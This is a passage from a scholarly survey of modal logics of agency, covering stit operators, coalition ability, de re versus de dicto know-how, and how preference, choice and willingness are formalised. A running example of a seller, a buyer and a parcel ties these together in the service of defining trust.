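means that j can see to it that φ is true next. The diamond finds an option, and the stit operator checks its outcomes. In their 2018 survey, Herzig and colleagues remark that this way of expressing ability gives an ordinary diamond and so conflicts with Kenny's judgements. That looks like a slip, since the button is a counterexample. "I can see to it that the card is red or black" is true at the moment of pressing, and both of the narrower claims are false.

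Stit logic also accounts for the fluke. Its version of "do implies can" is that an agent who sees to it that φ can see to it that φ. If a red card happens to come out of the machine, I have not seen to it that the card is red, because the option I took could also have produced a black one. The principle therefore doesn't imply that I can see to it that the card is red.

Marc Pauly's Coalition Logic goes directly to what a group C of agents can achieve:

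⟨[C]⟩φ

This is true when the members of C have a joint action such that, whatever everybody else does, φ is true in the next state. Herzig and Lorini (2009), in *Logics of individual and collective intentionality*, illustrate the powers of groups with two agents looking after a plant. Each can water it or do nothing. The plant survives if exactly one of them waters it and dies otherwise. Together they can keep it alive, but neither can do so alone, because whichever option one agent chooses, the other has an option that kills the plant.

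The order of "some" and "all" matters here. For each thing the second agent might do, there is something the first could do that would save the plant. Game theorists call this β-ability, and call the stronger notion that Brown's pattern expresses α-ability. Both agents have β-ability to keep the plant alive, but neither can make much use of it without knowing what the other will do.

Alternating-time temporal logic, which the computer scientists Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman developed, extends the pattern from single actions to strategies, which fix what to do at each step:

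⟨⟨C⟩⟩(φ U ψ)

C has a strategy that guarantees, whatever the others do, that φ stays true until ψ becomes true. For example, a seller with a lockable cupboard and a perfect courier has a strategy for keeping P reserved for i until i receives it.

Broersen, Herzig and Troquard proved in 2006 that one can translate Coalition Logic into stit logic with discrete time, with ◇[C cstit: Xφ] in place of ⟨[C]⟩φ. The translation needs the "next" operator, X. A plant may be certain to be alive at the next step, whatever anybody does, even though a gardener could then kill it at the step after. Without X, the translation would put both facts at the same moment, which is contradictory, because the gardener could not then see to it that a plant certain to be alive is dead.

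All of these operators give agents credit for what would have happened anyway. If φ is true on every history, every option guarantees it. *Know-How* notes that, under its own definition of ability, every agent has the ability to bring about the return of Halley's comet if that return is inevitable. The repaired definition of power has the same fault, since a seller who can send P has the power to make the comet return by sending P. Stit logicians avoid this with the "deliberative" stit, which adds to [j cstit: φ] the condition that φ might have been false, ◇¬φ. One can add the same condition to power. The condition would matter if the warehouse were going to dispatch a buyer's parcel automatically, because the buyer would not need to trust the seller to send it.

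### Defining these powers from action and necessity

Coalition Logic and alternating-time temporal logic take "C can ensure φ" as a basic operator. Such an operator may obey the right laws, but it assumes what a definition of power should explain. Herzig and Lorini's *A dynamic logic of agency I* (2010) instead defines the powers of agents and groups from two simpler ingredients, the operators of dynamic logic for action and an operator for historical necessity. The paper also shows how to reconstruct stit logic from these ingredients.

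The main change is in where the branching occurs. In the transition systems of the earlier definitions, several arrows for the same action could leave one state. In the Dynamic Logic of Agency, the action operator follows only what the agent actually does on a given history, as Does_j:α φ does, and the alternatives lie on other histories. The necessity operator □ means "on every history that is still possible", and ◇ is its dual. With ⊤ for a sentence that is true everywhere, one can write the two notions as follows:

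Cap(j, α) = ◇Does_j:α ⊤

Power(j, α, φ) = ◇Does_j:α ⊤ ∧ □(Does_j:α ⊤ → Does_j:α φ)

The agent j is capable of α if she does α on some possible history. She has the power to bring about φ by α if, in addition, φ is true afterwards on every possible history on which she does α. Without the first half of the second formula, the conditional would again be vacuously true when she does α on no possible history.

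"Do implies can" no longer needs a separate axiom. The actual history is one of the possible histories, so whatever is true on it is true on some possible history. Therefore, Does_j:α φ implies ◇Does_j:α φ.

Lorini, Troquard and colleagues, in *Grounding Power on Actions and Mental Attitudes*, built a larger system on this one and included the step from named to unnamed actions as an axiom. Let Ensures_j φ mean that j brings it about that φ is true next, whatever the others do. For a single agent, the axiom is:

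Does_j:α ⊤ → (Ensures_j φ ↔ □(Does_j:α ⊤ → Does_j:α φ))

If j is doing α, she ensures φ exactly when φ follows on every possible history on which she does α. Suppose she is handing the parcel P to the perfect courier. On every history on which she does that, i gets P, so she ensures that he gets it. If she is about to make tea instead, she does not ensure this, but ◇Ensures_j p (where p means "i has P") is still true, because on another possible history she hands over the parcel. This formula is the single-agent case of Pauly's operator. Lorini's sequel, *A dynamic logic of agency. II* (2010), specialises the framework to deterministic actions. According to Lorini and colleagues, it also contains a proof that a close variant of their system, without beliefs and goals, embeds Coalition Logic.

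Names for actions are also useful in computation. Herzig and Lorini report in their 2009 lectures that stit logic for groups is undecidable with three or more agents, so no program can determine for every formula whether it has a model. *A computationally grounded dynamic logic of agency, with application to legal actions* presents a later system that again defines "group G sees to it that φ" from dynamic operators, to mean that G is about to execute an action after which φ is true whatever the agents outside G can do at the same time. This logic is decidable.

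### The thief and the safe

All these definitions give power to people who don't know that they have it. A thief stands in front of a safe whose combination is 24-7-31. His fingers work, and if he dialled 24-7-31 the safe would open, so by the repaired definition he has the power to open it by dialling 24-7-31. He has no idea what the combination is, however. Herzig and colleagues used the thief in 2008 to illustrate what their definition left out, and wrote that a more appropriate one would add belief:

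After_j:α φ ∧ Bel_j After_j:α φ

The thief does not believe that dialling 24-7-31 would open the safe, so he does not have this kind of power. (Capability is still missing. A thief in handcuffs who knows that he cannot dial anything satisfies both halves vacuously.)

The definition must name each action by a description from which the agent can identify what to do, such as "dial 24-7-31". The thief knows that dialling the right combination would open the safe, and in a sense he can do it, since it is the same movement as dialling 24-7-31. But he cannot identify which combination is the right one. In Robert Moore's account of knowledge and action, summarised in *Know-How*, an agent can execute a plan only if he can identify each action in it.

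When we leave the action unnamed, there are two places to put the knowledge. The thief knows that some combination works. What he lacks is a combination that he knows to work. With K_j for "j knows that", the two claims are:

K_j ◇[j cstit: Xφ]

◇K_j [j cstit: Xφ]

On the first line, j knows that he has some option that guarantees φ. On the second, he has an option such that, if he takes it, he knows that it guarantees φ. Philosophers call these the de dicto and de re readings, respectively. Herzig and Lorini hold that only the de re formula expresses an agent's power.

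Their example is an agent who wants a light to be on and cannot tell whether it is on already. *Logics of agency* (2018), a set of lecture slides, tells a similar story about a blind woman named Ann. She can toggle the switch or leave it alone:

| What Ann does | Light is off now | Light is on now |
|---|---|---|
| Toggles the switch | on | off |
| Does nothing | off | on |

In each column some row leads to light, so whichever state she is in, she has an option that works. She knows this, so the de dicto formula is true. Neither row leads to light in both columns, so there is no option that she knows will work, and the de re formula is false. If somebody tells her the light is off, only the left column remains and both formulas are true.

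This distinction caused difficulties for alternating-time temporal logic. *Beyond knowing that* (2016) notes that adding a knowledge operator to the logic lets one express that an agent knows there is a strategy, when the aim was to express that there is a strategy the agent knows to work. Lorini and colleagues trace the difference to how the logics treat possibility, choice and time. Alternating-time logic and Coalition Logic combine all three in one operator, such as ⟨[j]⟩φ, so K_j can only go before or after it. In the stit formula, ◇ and the stit operator are separate, so K_j can go between them.

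The distinction also affects Kenny's cards. In the version with the button, the machine settled the colour only after I pressed it, but the cards could instead lie face down on a table in a fixed order. Suppose the seventh card is red. Then "take the seventh card" is an option whose only outcome is a red card, so on Brown's reading I can draw a red card. However, I have no option that I know will produce one, because I know of every card that it is red or black but don't know of any card that it is red. With a fixed order, therefore, the de re formula gives Kenny's judgements and Brown's reading alone does not.

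A buyer who relies on a seller to perform a named action doesn't need to care what she knows. Suppose that the thief is about to dial his birthday, 24 July 1931, out of superstition. Anyone who knows that this date is the combination can be sure that the safe will open, even though the thief does not know the combination. But if i tells the thief only to get the safe open, and leaves the method to him, success depends on whether the thief knows a method that works. The 2008 definition of trust can leave out this knowledge because it names the action, but a definition that covers delegating a result must include it.

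Knowing how to do something is also not enough for power. *Beyond knowing that* gives the example of a chef who knows how to cook Chinese dishes. This means that he could cook one if he had the ingredients and equipment, not that he can cook one right now. Without them, he lacks the power to cook one and is in the same position as the seller with an empty shelf.

### Power over another agent

Lorini and colleagues put action, belief and goals together in their Intentional Agency Logic. In it, Goal_j φ means that j has decided to pursue φ, and K_i φ means that i believes φ and φ is true. The central definition is the de re formula for knowing how:

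PowerOf(i, φ) = ◇K_i Ensures_i φ

An agent i has the power to bring about φ when there is something he could do such that, if he did it, he would correctly believe that he was ensuring φ. It can be proved that an agent who has such a power always correctly believes that he has it, so a seller who has forgotten the P at the back of a cupboard lacks the power to deliver it. But correct belief is weaker than knowledge in the usual sense. If the superstitious thief is convinced that his birthday will open the safe, and it happens to be the combination, he has the power to open it.

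Power over other people is then power to bring about certain facts about them. Social theorists disagree about what such power consists in. Some locate it in the ability to change what another person does, others in the other person's dependence. Lorini and colleagues define several notions, among them these:

- Influencing power, InflPower(i, j, α) = PowerOf(i, Goal_j Does_j:α ⊤): i has the power to ensure that j intends to do α. A buyer has it over a seller if he correctly believes that paying her would make her intend to send P. There is a matching definition for making j intend not to do α.
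- Persuasive power, PersPower(i, j, φ) = PowerOf(i, Bel_j φ): i has the power to ensure that j believes φ. A convincing receipt might give i the power to make j believe that he has paid, whether or not he has.
- Indirect power, IndPower(i, j, φ) = PowerOf(i, Ensures_j φ): i has the power to ensure that j brings about φ.
- Dependence, Dep(i, j, φ) = Goal_i Xφ ∧ □¬Ensures_R φ, where R is everybody except j: i wants φ, and the rest of the world cannot ensure it without j.

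The definition of dependence is broader than one might expect because, as the paper points out, its second half amounts to j's being able to prevent φ whatever the others do. So i depends for P on a neighbour who could always steal the parcel from i's doorstep, just as he depends on the only seller who stocks it. The paper also gives a narrower definition, on which i depends on a particular action α of j's if i wants φ and φ will be true only if j does α. This covers the seller but not the neighbour, since i depends on the neighbour *not* acting.

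Dependence and persuasion together can produce influence. In one example, country A is considering an embargo against country B. B has the power to persuade A that an embargo would lead to an attack, and B correctly believes that A thinks its goal of avoiding war depends on B not attacking. The logic implies that B has the power to influence A not to impose the embargo. The proof relies on the practical reasoning principle that an agent intends to do α if she wants φ and believes that φ will be true only if she does α. The same principle applies to refraining from an action. A wants to avoid war, believes it can do so only if B does not attack, and comes to believe that B will refrain only if there is no embargo, so A intends not to impose one. B need not be prepared to attack, since the argument requires only that A believe the threat.

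In basic stit logic, one agent can make another bring about only what was already inevitable. The logic assumes that agents' options are independent, so any option of i's can occur together with any option of j's. Suppose i's present option ensures that j sees to it that φ. Every one of j's options is compatible with i's, so every one of them would have to guarantee φ, and φ would be settled whatever anybody did. In Intentional Agency Logic, agents also choose independently at each moment, but Ensures concerns the next moment, so what i does now can shape what j intends then.

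The logic is also of limited use for the seller because it assumes that every agent performs exactly one action at each moment, and performs it only if it intends to. Suppose that j intends to send P now. She performs exactly one action, β, so she intends β. Her goals are consistent, and in no possible world does she perform two different actions at once, so she cannot intend both β and another action. Hence β is the sending of P, and she sends it. Lorini and colleagues state the general result as a theorem that an agent performs an action if and only if it intends to. Influencing what an agent intends is therefore as good as influencing what it does. But no model of the logic can include the seller with the burst pipe, who intends to send P this morning and has nothing left to send.

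## Choosing an operator for preference or choice

Actions and their possible results are enough to define capability and power. Willingness also depends on the agent's attitude to acting, so its definition needs a further operator. Logicians have not agreed on which one to use. Many follow Cohen and Levesque and use an operator for what an agent has settled on. Others rank states from worse to better, as economists do, and Lorini has tried to connect such rankings with what agents choose. All of this work uses the word "choice", but not always with the same meaning.

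### Options and decisions

The word "choice" can refer to having several options, as when the seller j can send P or keep it, or to what she settles on. While j is making up her mind, she has options but has not settled on one. She can also settle on something that is not among her options, like the seller with the burst pipe, who has decided to send P this morning but has no P to send.

*Reasoning about Choice*, by Van der Hoek, Troquard and Wooldridge, builds a logic around options. It treats a choice as a constraint on behaviour, so if I choose to work on my paper tonight, I rule out going to a party or the cinema. In a transition system, making a choice means deleting some of the arrows while leaving at least one arrow out of every state. An agent has a choice that leads to φ if some such deletion makes φ true. Deleting nothing also counts as a choice, which is convenient in a logic of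 options but would be odd in a logic of decisions, because someone who has ruled nothing out has not decided anything.

*Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991), an early logic of belief, desire and intention, uses both senses. Rao and Georgeff compare their models with decision trees, which have chance nodes and decision nodes. Whether i will pay is a matter of chance for j, so there is one possible world in which he pays and another in which he does not. Whether to send P is up to her, so each of those worlds branches into a future where she sends P and a future where she keeps it. Rao and Georgeff call these branches the choices available within a world. But they also describe goals as "chosen desires", which must be consistent and which the agent must believe to be achievable. A chosen desire is an attitude that the transition system does not determine,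 so two sellers with the same stock and buyers can have the same options but different goals.

To define willingness, we need to represent an agent's preference or choice. Stit logic and the logics of group power can describe options in detail, but they don't represent which option an agent favours.

### A yes-or-no operator

Desires are a poor guide to what people will do, because people can have conflicting desires and can want things they believe to be impossible. Herzig and Lorini's lecture slides, *Individual and Collective Intentionality* (2009), give the example of someone who wants to marry Ann and also wants to marry Beth. Cohen and Levesque's *Intention is choice with commitment* pays little attention to desire and uses a notion that Meyer and colleagues describe as desire filtered by the agent's beliefs about what is realisable.

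Pref_j works like Bel_j, but it uses C_j(w), the set of worlds that j has selected in world w, instead of B_j(w), the set of worlds that fit her beliefs in w. A world is either in C_j(w) or outside it, which Herzig and Lorini call the simple case, with "no degrees, no orderings".

Since a course of events runs through each world, j can select worlds for what happens in them later. Her goals are therefore formulas of the form

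Pref_j Eventually φ

Cohen and Levesque say that j has the *achievement goal* that φ if she believes that φ is false at present and selects only worlds in which φ eventually becomes true. For example, j may believe that she is not rich and select only worlds in which she eventually becomes rich.

Their other main assumption is realism. Every world that j selects must be one that she believes possible, so C_j(w) is a subset of B_j(w). Whatever is true in all the worlds of the larger set is true in all those of the smaller one, which gives the principle

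Bel_j φ → Pref_j φ

Realism prevents agents from having goals they believe to be hopeless. Suppose j believes that φ will never be true (Bel_j Henceforth ¬φ). By realism, she also prefers that φ never be true (Pref_j Henceforth ¬φ). But "henceforth ¬φ" is the negation of "eventually φ", and by the KD axiom she cannot prefer both a proposition and its negation. So Pref_j Eventually φ is false.

The same principle also makes an agent prefer whatever she is certain of, even when it is unwelcome. If j believes that postage will go up next month, then it goes up in every world she believes possible, and so in every world she selects. She therefore prefers a rise in postage. Since she also believes that it has not gone up yet, she even has the achievement goal that it go up. Herzig and Lorini exclude such cases from intention by adding the condition that the agent believes the others, nature included,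 will not bring about φ anyway. The postal service will raise its prices without j's help, so she does not intend the rise, but Pref_j still applies to it.

### Goal, Pref or Ch

The postage example is a reason to name the operator carefully. "j prefers that postage go up" is false in ordinary English. "j has settled on a course of events in which postage goes up" is at least defensible, because she has to settle on one of the courses of events she thinks possible, and all of them include the rise. Preferring also involves comparing two things, which this operator does not involve.

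The notation has changed several times. Cohen and Levesque used "choice" in their title but wrote the operator as Goal. Herzig and colleagues wrote Pref in 2008. A year later, the lecture slides used Choice, and *A logic of trust and reputation* used a logic of beliefs and choices. Later work on trust from Toulouse writes Ch, so that "i has the goal φ" becomes Ch_i Eventually φ. Meyer and colleagues returned to Pref in 2015 because stit logicians already used "choice" for options. Each name can be misunderstood, but the structure is always a set of selected worlds and an operator for what they have in common. Ch is the better label because it leaves Pref free for comparisons, provided that we call the alternatives open to an agent "options".

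### Weaker and different kinds of realism

With any normal operator, an agent chooses everything that logically follows from his choices. With realism, he also chooses whatever he believes will follow from them. A standard example is a patient who chooses to go to the dentist and believes that it will hurt. The visit hurts in every world he believes possible, and therefore in every world he has selected, so he has chosen the pain.

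A weaker condition, which Meyer and colleagues attribute to Sadek, requires only that the selected worlds and the believed worlds overlap. It replaces the principle above with

¬(Bel_j φ ∧ Pref_j ¬φ)

Now j can believe that postage will go up without choosing the increase, but she still cannot choose that it stay the same. The patient cannot choose a painless visit, because at least one selected world fits his beliefs, and the visit hurts in that world. But he need not have chosen the pain, since the visit may be painless in other selected worlds.

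Weak realism also blocks useful inferences along with the unwelcome ones. If j chooses to send P and believes that sending it will get P to i, we would like to conclude that she has chosen a course of events in which i gets P, but weak realism does not let us. Su and others propose a more radical repair, which keeps beliefs and preferences consistent and blocks the dentist inference by replacing the accessibility relation for preference with a more general structure. The drawback, as Meyer and colleagues note, is that preferring "φ and ψ" no longer implies preferring φ and preferring ψ. A seller could then prefer to send P and enclose a receipt without preferring to send P.

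Rao and Georgeff use "strong realism" for a principle in the opposite direction, from goals to beliefs. Their worlds branch, so they can express that φ is true in some future open to the agent. If j has the goal that there be a future in which i gets P, their principle requires her to believe that there is such a future. This makes sense for options, because an agent should not aim at an option she thinks she lacks. It would make no sense for Cohen and Levesque's goals, because j would have to believe that everything she had chosen would come true, and so could never doubt her own success.

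### Ordering states

An operator without degrees gives a buyer limited information. One seller might part with P for another euro, while a second would not part with it at any price. At the current price, both have selected only worlds in which they keep P, so the same formula is true of both. In *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, Wellman and Doyle (1991) made a similar complaint about planning in artificial intelligence. They argued that goals alone are an insufficient basis for choosing an action and that the utilities of decision theory are a better one, although goals are easier to compute with. They kept goals but defined their meaning in terms of preferences.

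Kurzen, in *A Logic for Cooperation, Actions and Preferences*, adds a preference ordering to a logic of what groups can do. She considers preferences over actions but chooses preferences over states, because agents act by changing the state and can use their preferences among states to decide how to act. For each agent j, the model contains a reflexive and transitive relation between states, "t is at least as good for j as s". A modal operator expresses that φ is true in some state at least as good for j as the present one.

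Such an operator describes what j would welcome, whether or not j can get it. To connect preferences with actions, Kurzen has to add formulas that mean "every performance of α leads to a state that is at least as good for j as the present one", and a version for "strictly better". The other operators can express that all performances of α lead to states with a certain property, and that all the better states have a certain property, but they cannot express that the *same* state is both a result of α and better than the present one.

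The new formulas can express, for example, that a group can achieve φ without leaving any of its members worse off. But they compare the results of an action only with the present state. Suppose one buyer reliably pays 2 for P and another reliably pays 3. Sending P to either buyer leads to a strictly better state for j, so the same formula is true of both actions and does not show which one she should prefer.

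### From states to actions

To compare two actions, we need to extend the ordering of states to actions. This is easy if each action has only one possible result, because the better action is the one with the better result. It is harder if the results are uncertain.

Suppose that j must decide whether to send P before she knows whether i will pay. Her outcomes are worth the following amounts to her:

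| What j does | i pays | i does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| Sends P | 3 | 0 |
| Keeps P | 1 | 1 |

She ranks sending P and receiving payment first, keeping P second, and sending P for nothing last. This ranking of outcomes doesn't imply a preference between sending and keeping. Sending is better if i pays and keeping is better if he does not, so neither action is at least as good as the other in both columns.

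Several rules would settle the matter:

- Maximin compares the worst results. Sending can bring 0 and keeping brings at least 1, so j keeps P.
- Maximax compares the best results. Sending can bring 3 and keeping brings at most 1, so she sends P.
- Expected value weights each result by its probability. If i pays with probability q, sending is worth 3q + 0(1 − q) = 3q on average, and keeping is worth 1. She sends P if 3q > 1, that is, if the chance of payment exceeds one third.

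Maximin and maximax need only the ordering, but they ignore how likely payment is, so they are poor rules for a seller who knows something about her customers. A seller who follows maximin will refuse a buyer who has paid promptly for twenty years, because he might not pay this time. One who follows maximax will send P to a known fraudster if there is any possibility that he pays.

Expected value avoids both mistakes but requires more than an ordering. Raising i's offer from 3 to 10 doesn't change the order of the outcomes, but j should now send P if the chance of payment exceeds one tenth. If that chance is one fifth, j should send P for 10 but not for 3. So an ordering of states doesn't determine which action is better, even with exact probabilities. We also need to know *how much* better one state is than another, which Kurzen's models and most of the logics in this field don't include.

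### Plausibility and desirability

*A Qualitative Theory of Cognitive Attitudes and their Change* (Lorini 2021) lets beliefs affect preferences without using numbers. In its models, each agent has an information set, which contains the worlds she cannot rule out. She orders these worlds once by plausibility and once by desirability, and any two of them are comparable in both orderings. The orderings are independent because Lorini wants to describe ideally rational agents, who do not engage in wishful thinking.

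He defines several attitudes from these orderings:

- An agent *believes* φ if φ is true in all the most plausible worlds.
- She *desires* φ if φ is false in all the least desirable worlds.
- She *strongly desires* φ if every world where φ is true is more desirable than every world where φ is false.

Desire in this sense is a weak condition. In the seller's case, the least desirable worlds are those where she sends P and i does not pay, so she desires to keep P and also desires to send P and have i pay. If she desires that i pay, she also desires that he pay and be rude about it, because no worst world contains payment, and so none contains payment with rudeness. The same does not follow for strong desire. If every world with payment is better than every world without it, she strongly desires payment, but she need not strongly desire payment with rudeness, which may be worse than payment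 with thanks.

For comparisons, Lorini distinguishes optimistic and pessimistic agents. An optimist considers φ at least as good as ψ if, for every world where ψ is true, some world where φ is true is at least as desirable. A pessimist considers φ at least as good as ψ if, for every world where φ is true, some world where ψ is true is at most as desirable. In effect, the optimist compares the best cases and the pessimist the worst, as in maximax and maximin. *Realistic* preference uses the same definitions but considers only the most plausible worlds.

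We can apply realistic preference to the seller, assuming that she has not yet decided what to do. If she finds payment and non-payment equally plausible, all the outcomes in the table are relevant, so she prefers sending as an optimist and keeping as a pessimist. If she believes that i will pay, the worlds in which she sends P for nothing are no longer relevant. Sending is then worth 3 and keeping 1, so she prefers sending on either definition. If she believes that i won't pay, sending is worth 0 and keeping 1, so she prefers keeping on either definition. A pessimist will therefore now send P to the buyer who has paid for twenty years, and an optimist will not send it to the fraudster.

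This improves on maximin and maximax, but it treats all but the most plausible worlds as impossible. Suppose an unpaid parcel would cost j 100, enough to ruin her. By expected value, she should send P only if 3q − 100(1 − q) > 1, which requires a chance of payment above 98 per cent. On Lorini's definition, she prefers to send it as soon as she finds payment more plausible than non-payment, even if she is a pessimist, because her pessimism covers only the most plausible worlds.

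### Choice as a further primitive

Lorini adds a choice function to the models rather than defining an agent's choice as the action she realistically prefers, although that definition would be natural with belief and realistic preference in place. The function assigns to each agent in each world the action she performs there, and he adds a formula play(j, α) that is true when j performs α. The only constraint on the function is independence: if j thinks it possible that she will send P and also thinks it possible that i will pay, she must think it possible that both will happen.

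Lorini uses preference to define a rational agent. An optimistic or pessimistic agent is rational if, whenever she performs α, she considers performing α realistically at least as good as not performing it, comparing the two optimistically or pessimistically according to her type. Lorini proves that a rational agent considers her action at least as good as any other she may choose. He also proves that if all agents are rational and have correct beliefs about what the others are doing, their actions form a Nash equilibrium, a combination of actions in which no agent has reason to change her action alone.

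This theory's basic notions are the information set, the two orderings and the choice function. Belief, desire and preference are derived from the orderings, but choice is not derived. Rationality only limits which actions can go with which attitudes, and when two actions are equally good, either is rational.

The definition of rationality also depends on when we consult the agent's beliefs. Suppose j has decided to send P and is certain that she will, so that she sends P in all her most plausible worlds and keeps it in none. If she is an optimist, the condition for rationality is vacuously true, and she counts as rational even if her decision is foolish. If she is a pessimist, the condition requires a plausible world in which she does not send P, so she counts as irrational no matter how sensible her decision is. Lorini assumes in his main example that an agent's beliefs are those she has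 just before she chooses, so the problem need not arise there. But the theory then describes an agent who is still deliberating, whereas Cohen and Levesque's operator describes one who has finished.

We could try to derive their operator from Lorini's orderings by letting C_j(w) contain the most desirable of the most plausible worlds. These worlds all fit j's beliefs, so realism follows without a separate assumption. But this construction assumes that everybody follows maximax. If j finds payment and non-payment equally plausible, her most desirable plausible world is the one in which she sends P and i pays. She would then count as having chosen to send P, even if she is a cautious seller who is about to put it back on the shelf. We could instead select the worlds in which she follows some other rule, but we would have to specify that rule in advance and assume that she always acts on it.

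### Whether preference settles choice

Economists have a tradition of working in the opposite direction, from choice to preference. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed to rebuild the theory of consumer behaviour on observable purchases, without the concept of utility. If a customer buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, her purchase reveals that she prefers the basket she bought. The theory is still testable because it requires her choices to be consistent. If she has bought the first basket when she could afford the second, she must not buy the second when she can afford the first.

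If preference is whatever choice reveals, then preference determines choice by definition, and a logician would need only one of the two notions. This notion of preference would be of little use to a buyer, because he would learn that j prefers to send P only by seeing her send it.

A choice can also leave the agent's preference unclear. When j keeps P, she may value it more than the price, or she may value it less and doubt that i will pay. With the payoffs in the table, she will keep P if she thinks the chance of payment is one quarter, even though she would much rather have 3 than P. The philosopher Daniel Hausman has argued on such grounds that choices reveal preferences only if we already know the agent's beliefs. The statistician Leonard Savage showed in 1954 that enough choices among gambles, if they satisfy certain axioms, determine both an agent's probabilities and her utilities.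 This answers the objection in principle, but few buyers can offer a seller that many gambles before ordering.

Amartya Sen's objection in *Rational Fools* (1977) concerns motives. He distinguishes sympathy from commitment. If another person's suffering makes me miserable and I help him, I act from sympathy, and helping makes me better off too. If I help because I think it right, although I expect that another available act would leave me better off, I act from commitment. In Sen's example, two boys find a large apple and a small one. The first boy invites the second to choose, then complains when he takes the large apple. When asked which he would have taken, the first boy says the small one, and the second points out that this is the one he got. If the first boy had been willing to take the small apple out of sympathy, he would have had no reason to complain. His anger suggests that he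 would have taken it out of politeness, while wanting the large one.

The same can happen to a seller. Suppose j has promised to sell P to i, and then k offers twice as much. She would be better off and happier selling to k, and she feels no particular warmth towards i, but she sends P to i because she gave her word. On Samuelson's approach, she has revealed a preference for selling to i at the lower price. Sen thought it a mistake to use one ordering to represent a person's interests, her idea of what she ought to do and her actual conduct, because these can differ. He suggested that we also need rankings of preference orderings, to describe someone who wishes her preferences were less selfish.

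The most common reply is that Sen uses "preference" too narrowly. Hausman takes a preference to be an overall ranking that reflects everything the agent considers relevant, including promises. By that standard j does prefer to send P to i, and Sen's cases show only that people sometimes prefer what is worse for them. Philip Pettit accepts that commitments can change a person's goals but finds it hard to understand how she could act on goals that are in no sense her own. Some economists, notably Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, reply that economics uses "preference" only to summarise choices, so an argument about motives does not affect it.

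That last reply works only if an ordering can summarise the choices. In a later paper Sen imagined a guest who declines the last apple in the bowl but would take one of two. She chooses nothing over an apple in the first case and an apple over nothing in the second, which breaks Samuelson's rule. We can restore consistency by describing her options more finely, since taking the last apple is a different act from taking one of several. But if we may redescribe options whenever an inconsistency appears, no behaviour could count against the theory.

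Much of the disagreement between Sen and Hausman is about the meaning of "preference", but anyone defining willingness has to choose one meaning. If j's preferences include the weight she gives to her promise, they are a good guide to what she will do, but we can't learn them from her interests alone. If they measure only how well off she would be, i should expect his parcel to go to k if he relies on them. Lorini's choice function allows this second reading. A model can contain a seller who ranks selling to k above selling to i, believes that k will pay, and still sends P to i. Lorini's theory can describe her, unlike a theory that derived her choice from that ranking, though it classifies her as irrational, which seems harsh on someone who keeps a promise.

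## Defining willingness as a preference for acting

An agent who is willing to do something prefers, in some sense, the worlds in which she does it. In 2008 Herzig and colleagues turned this idea into a definition, using Cohen and Levesque's yes-or-no operator for the preference:

Will(j, α) = Pref_j Does_j:α ⊤

Since ⊤ is true everywhere, Does_j:α ⊤ means that j is about to do α, whatever the result. The seller j is therefore willing to send the product P if she is about to send it in every world she prefers.

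The definition covers willingness to act here and now. A seller who plans to post P on Friday has what Herzig and colleagues call a future-directed intention, Pref_j Eventually Does_j:send ⊤. On Tuesday she is not yet willing under this definition, even if P is already packed. The definition is narrow so that we can say people do what they prefer to do and can do. If a preference for sending P at some time were enough, that principle would imply that she sends it on Tuesday.

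In *Against the Distinction Between Intentions for the Future and Intentions for the Present*, Brozzo (2021) argues against using these two kinds of intention to explain how we plan and perform bodily actions. The definition can be kept even if she is right, because it uses a single operator for both cases. They differ only in whether j prefers sending now or sending eventually.

### Two axioms that link preference to action

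By itself, the definition does not guarantee that a seller who can send P and prefers to send it does so. Hübner, Lorini and colleagues (2009), in *From cognitive trust theories to computational trust*, linked preference to action with two axioms:

(¬After_j:α ⊥ ∧ Pref_j Does_j:α ⊤) → Does_j:α ⊤

Does_j:α ⊤ → Pref_j Does_j:α ⊤

In words, if j can do α and prefers to do it, she is about to do it. If she is about to do α, she prefers to do it. By analogy with "do implies can", we can call these axioms "can and prefers implies does" and "does implies prefers". Hübner and colleagues also used the logic KD for preference instead of KD45, so an agent need not prefer to have the preferences she has.

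From these axioms and "do implies can", they derived an equivalence:

(Cap(j, α) ∧ Will(j, α)) ↔ Does_j:α ⊤

The proof from left to right takes one step. If j is capable of α and willing to do it, then ¬After_j:α ⊥ and Pref_j Does_j:α ⊤ are true, so j is about to do α by "can and prefers implies does".

From right to left, suppose that Does_j:α ⊤ is true.

1. "Do implies can", with ⊤ in place of φ, gives ¬After_j:α ¬⊤.
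2. ¬⊤ is the same as ⊥, so ¬After_j:α ⊥ is true and j is capable of α.
3. "Does implies prefers" gives Pref_j Does_j:α ⊤, so j is willing to do α.

The equivalence gives the right results for the sellers we started with. The unpaid seller has P on her shelf and isn't about to send it, so she is unwilling. The seller with the burst pipe sends P in all the worlds she prefers, but no arrow for sending leaves the actual world, so "can and prefers implies does" doesn't apply to her. She can therefore be willing without sending P, which Intentional Agency Logic did not allow.

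The equivalence also shortens the definition of trust. The buyer i now only has to believe that j is about to send P, rather than that she is capable of sending it and intends to. Hübner and colleagues therefore reduced the four conditions to three: i has the goal, believes that j will act, and believes that her action will achieve the goal. The separate beliefs about capability and intention still matter when i does not trust j and has to find a remedy.

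However, an agent who is capable of α is willing to do it now if and only if he does it. The logic rules out a seller who can send P and is willing to send it at this moment but doesn't. One defence is that a present intention leads straight to an attempt. Lorini, Herzig and Castelfranchi (2006) quote the philosopher Brian O'Shaughnessy, who held that an agent necessarily begins trying to act once he realises that this is the moment at which he intends to act. But the axiom is stronger than O'Shaughnessy's principle, because it requires the agent to do the action and not only to try.

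The difference matters when success is partly luck. The permissive definition of capability counts the novice at darts as capable of hitting the bullseye. Suppose she takes aim, and in every world she prefers, she is about to hit it. The axiom "can and prefers implies does" then implies that she hits it, and the same holds for every novice with that preference. The definition causes little trouble without this axiom. One can avoid the problem by naming only basic actions, such as throwing, or by putting an attempt between the preference and the action, as later logics do.

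The axioms and the equivalence come from the literature. The verdict on the novice is newly derived from them, as are the verdicts on the cases that follow, except those credited to a named author.

### An indifferent seller

Suppose that j doesn't care whether she sends P to i or puts it back on the shelf. She sends it in some of her preferred worlds and shelves it in others. Since she does neither action in all of them, Pref_j Does_j:send ⊤ and Pref_j Does_j:shelve ⊤ are both false. By "does implies prefers", she only does what she prefers to do, so her indifference prevents her from either sending P or shelving it.

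The 2009 logic has models in which this happens. It requires some agent to be acting at every moment, but that agent can be i, while j stands motionless with P in her hands. Intentional Agency Logic rules this case out, because in it every agent performs exactly one action at each moment and acts only intentionally. Whatever j does, she does in every world compatible with her goals, so those worlds are never divided between two actions.

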